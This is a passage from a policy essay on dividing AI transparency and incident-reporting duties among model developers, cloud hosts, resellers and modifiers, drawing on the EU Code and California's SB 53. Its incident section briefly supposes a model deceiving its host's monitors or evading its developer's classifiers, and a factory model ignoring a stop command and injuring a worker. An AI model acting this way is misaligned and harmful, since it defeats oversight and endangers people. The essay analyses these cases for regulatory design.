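Europe already has something close to a deployment inventory. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* has a field for distribution channels, where the provider lists each way it has made the model available in the Union, such as through an API, a business software suite, a phone app or an open-source repository. For each one, the provider gives the level of access (such as access to the weights, or "black-box" access, where customers see only outputs) and a link to information about how to get access, if there is one.

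Only regulators can see this list. The AI Office can request it for itself or for a national authority, but must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and can ask only for what is strictly necessary. Companies that build on the model get a different list, which covers the ways they could obtain the model. The public has no right to see either list, though the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation.

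The recipients must also keep what they receive confidential and protect it from theft, according to the introductory note in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of the same text.

The field has two weaknesses as an inventory. Developers only have to list methods, so one could write "subscription access through cloud platforms" without naming Amazon or Google. A link to AWS's website would identify the host, but a model inside another company's branded product might have no such link. The access level is also ambiguous for a cloud copy. Bedrock's customers have black-box access to Claude, while AWS holds the weights, and the form doesn't specify whose access to record. A regulator worried about theft would want to know about AWS's access. Adding the operator's name and a separate line for whoever holds the weights would fix both problems with little extra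 work.

The form has no field for usage figures, but its field for the energy used in training has a sensible rule for missing information. A provider that can't estimate the figure because its hardware or computing supplier hasn't given it the data may enter "N/A", but should disclose what kind of information it lacks. The Transparency Index has a similar rule. Both are better than leaving a blank, because readers learn that the facts exist and that another company has them.

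### When the host hears of an incident first

SB 53's рule on incidents has the broadest scope. According to AGORA's copy, a frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The sentence doesn't mention deployment, so the duty covers incidents involving an unaltered copy on a partner's servers, a downloaded copy, or a model the developer uses only in-house.

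The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a host that loses a copy to hackers has not necessarily had a critical safety incident. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it "against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's controls. On Bedrock, AWS does the longer-term monitoring, so if Claude deceived AWS's monitors, a lawyer could argue that it hadn't deceived Anthropic. Evading Anthropic's classifiers, which also run on Bedrock, would fit the definition better, but the legislature seems to have had in mind a developer that monitors its own model.

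Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose a factory uses a frontier model on a partner's cloud to schedule maintenance. The model ignores a command to stop and restarts a machine, injuring a worker. Loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident. The factory tells the partner on March 1, and the partner investigates before telling the developer on March 11.

The developer has 15 days from its own discovery of the accident, so it must report by March 26. The state may hear of the accident 25 days after the host did without anyone having broken the law. If the developer finds on March 11 that the model still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That deadline would fall on March 12, eleven days after the host first heard.

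| Rule | Last day to tell the state |
|---|---|
| SB 53, if the host tells the developer on March 11 | March 26 |
| SB 53, if the host never tells the developer | No deadline |
| Host must tell the developer within three days | March 19 |
| Host's knowledge counts as the developer's | March 16 |
| Host must report to the state itself within 15 days | March 16 |

Only the first two rows describe current law. The fourth rule would be unfair to developers, because if a host waited 16 days to tell the developer, the developer would be in breach before it knew anything. Still, if Anthropic's accounts tell investors that AWS serves Claude on its behalf, the state could argue that AWS is Anthropic's agent and that AWS's knowledge therefore counts as Anthropic's. That argument might well fail, because accountants and courts use the word "agent" differently.

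The third and fifth rules are better because each company is responsible for its own delay. They also work together, since the host would send the state a short report and the developer would then explain how the model had failed.

A host can already report voluntarily. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from members of the public, presumably including companies. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. It may also pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The act doesn't provide for it to forward a host's warning to the developer.

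Large developers could close much of the gap by contract. A developer could promise in its safety framework that every host will warn it within three days, and put the same deadline in its hosting contracts. Leaving the clause out of a contract would then breach the framework, which the act requires the developer to follow. But the act doesn't require the promise, so a developer that would rather not be warned could write a framework that covers only its own monitoring.

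### A layered allocation

No law described so far divides the report among the companies in the chain. The following allocation is a synthesis of SB 53's transparency report, the EU's channel list and limited duties for modifiers, and the Index's way of treating missing information.

- The developer reports on the model and lists its channels, naming the operator of each and whoever holds the weights.
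- The operator, meaning the company that runs inference, reports how much people use the model and which safeguards are active on its servers.
- A company that modifies the model reports what it changed, why, and which model it started from.
- Where the law places no duty on the operator or modifier, the developer reports what it can find out and names the company that has the rest.

Incidents can involve several of these layers, so any company in the chain that learns of one would warn the developer, and the operator would also report it to the state.

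One reason to make the developer the default reporter is that, according to Partnership on AI, model providers make the main decisions about a model's development, deployment and distribution, and are well placed to collect and analyse information about its effects. A developer is less able to collect that information when the model runs on a partner's cloud and the developer can't read the logs. But it can still bargain for information before it hands over the weights, which a regulator with no authority over the host can't do.

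The division also suits different readers. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that some people need information about a model, some about the whole system and some about the company. A biosecurity researcher may want the developer's tests, while a hospital wants to know who monitors the service it buys.

| Arrangement | Developer reports | Partner or user reports |
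|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct service | Model, channel, usage and safeguards | Nothing |
| 2. Cloud copy | Model and channel | Cloud provider: usage and server safeguards |
| 3. API resale | Model, channel, usage and server safeguards | Reseller: safeguards in its product |
| 4. Hosted fine-tune | Model, channel, usage and server safeguards | Customer: its changes |
| 5. Weight transfer | Original model and the transfer | Partner: changes, usage and safeguards |
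| 6. Open download | Model and its publication | Large operators and modifiers, if the law covers them |

The entry for API resale shows why a simple version of the allocation is not enough. Anthropic operates the model behind Marta, but the Lisbon firm writes Marta's instructions. If the firm removed an instruction to refer medical questions to a doctor, Anthropic might not notice. The firm therefore has to describe the safeguards in its own product, although it has no server logs to report.

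For Claude on Bedrock, who reports what depends on whether the law covers hosts. If it does, Anthropic lists Bedrock and AWS supplies the usage figures. Under SB 53's current scope, AWS has no duty as a host, so Anthropic would report by default. It could publish a total that AWS had agreed to provide, or state that AWS has the figure and hasn't shared it. The second option would leave the total unpublished, but lawmakers would learn which company to cover next.

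The allocation would more clearly have improved the Bing launch. OpenAI would have had to add Microsoft to its list of channels by the day of the preview. Bing's users could then have found out which model they were talking to if the list were public, and the regulator would have known even if it were confidential.

The allocation also covers the coding company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to an open model. The company would have to name the original model and describe its own training even if it isn't a frontier developer under SB 53. Europe's one-third threshold would be a poor test for when this duty applies, because the insecure-code experiment needed so little computation. A sensible rule would require everyone who modifies a model commercially to name the original model and state the purpose of the change, but would require test results only for larger or riskier changes.

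Reporting remains weakest for openly downloaded models. The developer can report that it published the weights and perhaps how often people downloaded them, but one download can serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Partnership on AI's 2026 review also found that guidance on reporting the effects of open models is hard to put into practice. Extending reporting to large hosts would capture some of this use, since a cloud provider that sells access to an open model can count the tokens, but nobody would report on private copies.

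### Ignorance by contract

The rule on missing information could encourage developers to stay ignorant. The Transparency Index generally gives a developer the point when a contract forbids disclosure, if the developer is clear about the restriction. That is reasonable for a voluntary index, which can't rewrite contracts. In a law, the same exception would let two companies agree to keep usage secret and then cite their agreement as the reason for not reporting it.

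A law could make such clauses unenforceable against the regulator. It could also let a developer answer "our host has this information" only if it had asked the host for the information in writing, and only for a limited time, say two reporting periods. After that, the developer would need a contract that gave it the figures. This would be hard on a small developer whose host refused to negotiate, and in that case it would be better to place the duty directly on the host.

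### Customers' secrets and rival companies

Hospitals, banks and law firms may object to any report based on their use of a model. The operator can report usage totals without quoting prompts, and the Partnership on AI review supports the view that hosts can study usage while protecting privacy. Totals can still identify someone. If a country has only one shipbuilder, the total for "shipbuilding" describes that company's use, so operators would have to merge small categories.

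Incident reports need more detail, but perhaps less than customers fear. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A hospital could reasonably require its host to leave patients' names out of a report, but not to keep the incident secret.

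Developers and partners may also want to hide new deals, since a list of channels could reveal that a phone maker is testing a rival's model months before launch. The EU keeps the whole list confidential, which protects the deal but leaves customers uninformed even after launch. It would be better to give the regulator the list immediately and publish each entry once the product is on sale. If a company redacts an entry, the law could apply SB 53's rule for published documents, which requires the developer to describe the redaction, justify it as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years.

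Competition between the companies makes sharing information harder. Amazon sells Claude on Bedrock and develops Nova, while Anthropic sells its own platform to AWS customers. If AWS had to give Anthropic a list of Bedrock customers and their token counts, Anthropic's sales staff would know which customers to pursue. AWS already sees which customers prefer Claude to Nova.

The solution is to send different details to different recipients. AWS could give Anthropic one total for each model and region, and customer-level information only to the regulator. Anthropic would learn little of commercial value from the total, since it can already estimate volume from the payments it receives. Safety warnings would need an exception, because Anthropic and the hosts need to identify the account if one customer appears to be attacking Claude through several clouds. The law could limit their use of that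 information to security.

### Work for small firms

A small reseller has good reason to fear another report, but under this allocation it would not have to count usage when the developer or a cloud provider runs the model. The Lisbon firm would fill in a short form on what Marta is for, which model it uses and what safeguards the firm has added. It would update the form when any of these changed and warn its supplier of serious incidents.

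Operators already do most of the counting. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of ways to govern AI while it is running, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex platform count the tokens in each request, and that Anthropic's customers can get usage broken down by model and by API key. A monthly total would mostly require adding up existing numbers and having someone check them.

Finding out what people use the tokens for is more expensive than counting them, because an operator has to classify conversations, as Anthropic does for the Economic Index. Many customers also don't want anyone to classify their conversations. A law could therefore require token totals from every commercial operator above a modest size, and information about use only from the largest.

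Automation may also reduce the cost of describing safeguards. Paul and Nandy tested their compliance software on two business systems and report that it found everything a manual audit had, with about 75% less audit labour. Two systems are a small sample, and a firm with four employees might spend more on installing the software than it saved. A one-page form is more realistic for a firm of that size.

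### Counting twice

Splitting the report could lead two companies to count the same use. The direct and indirect labels from carbon reporting would prevent this. If a customer switches from Anthropic's platform to Bedrock at noon, each company counts only the usage from its own half of the day as direct. The Lisbon firm reports no tokens because Anthropic has already counted Marta's.

When the host and the developer both report the factory accident, the state gets the host's account of what the model did on March 1 and the developer's account of why. The state only needs to know that both reports concern the same event. The host could put a reference number on its first report and include that number in its warning to the developer, so that the annual statistics count the injured worker once.
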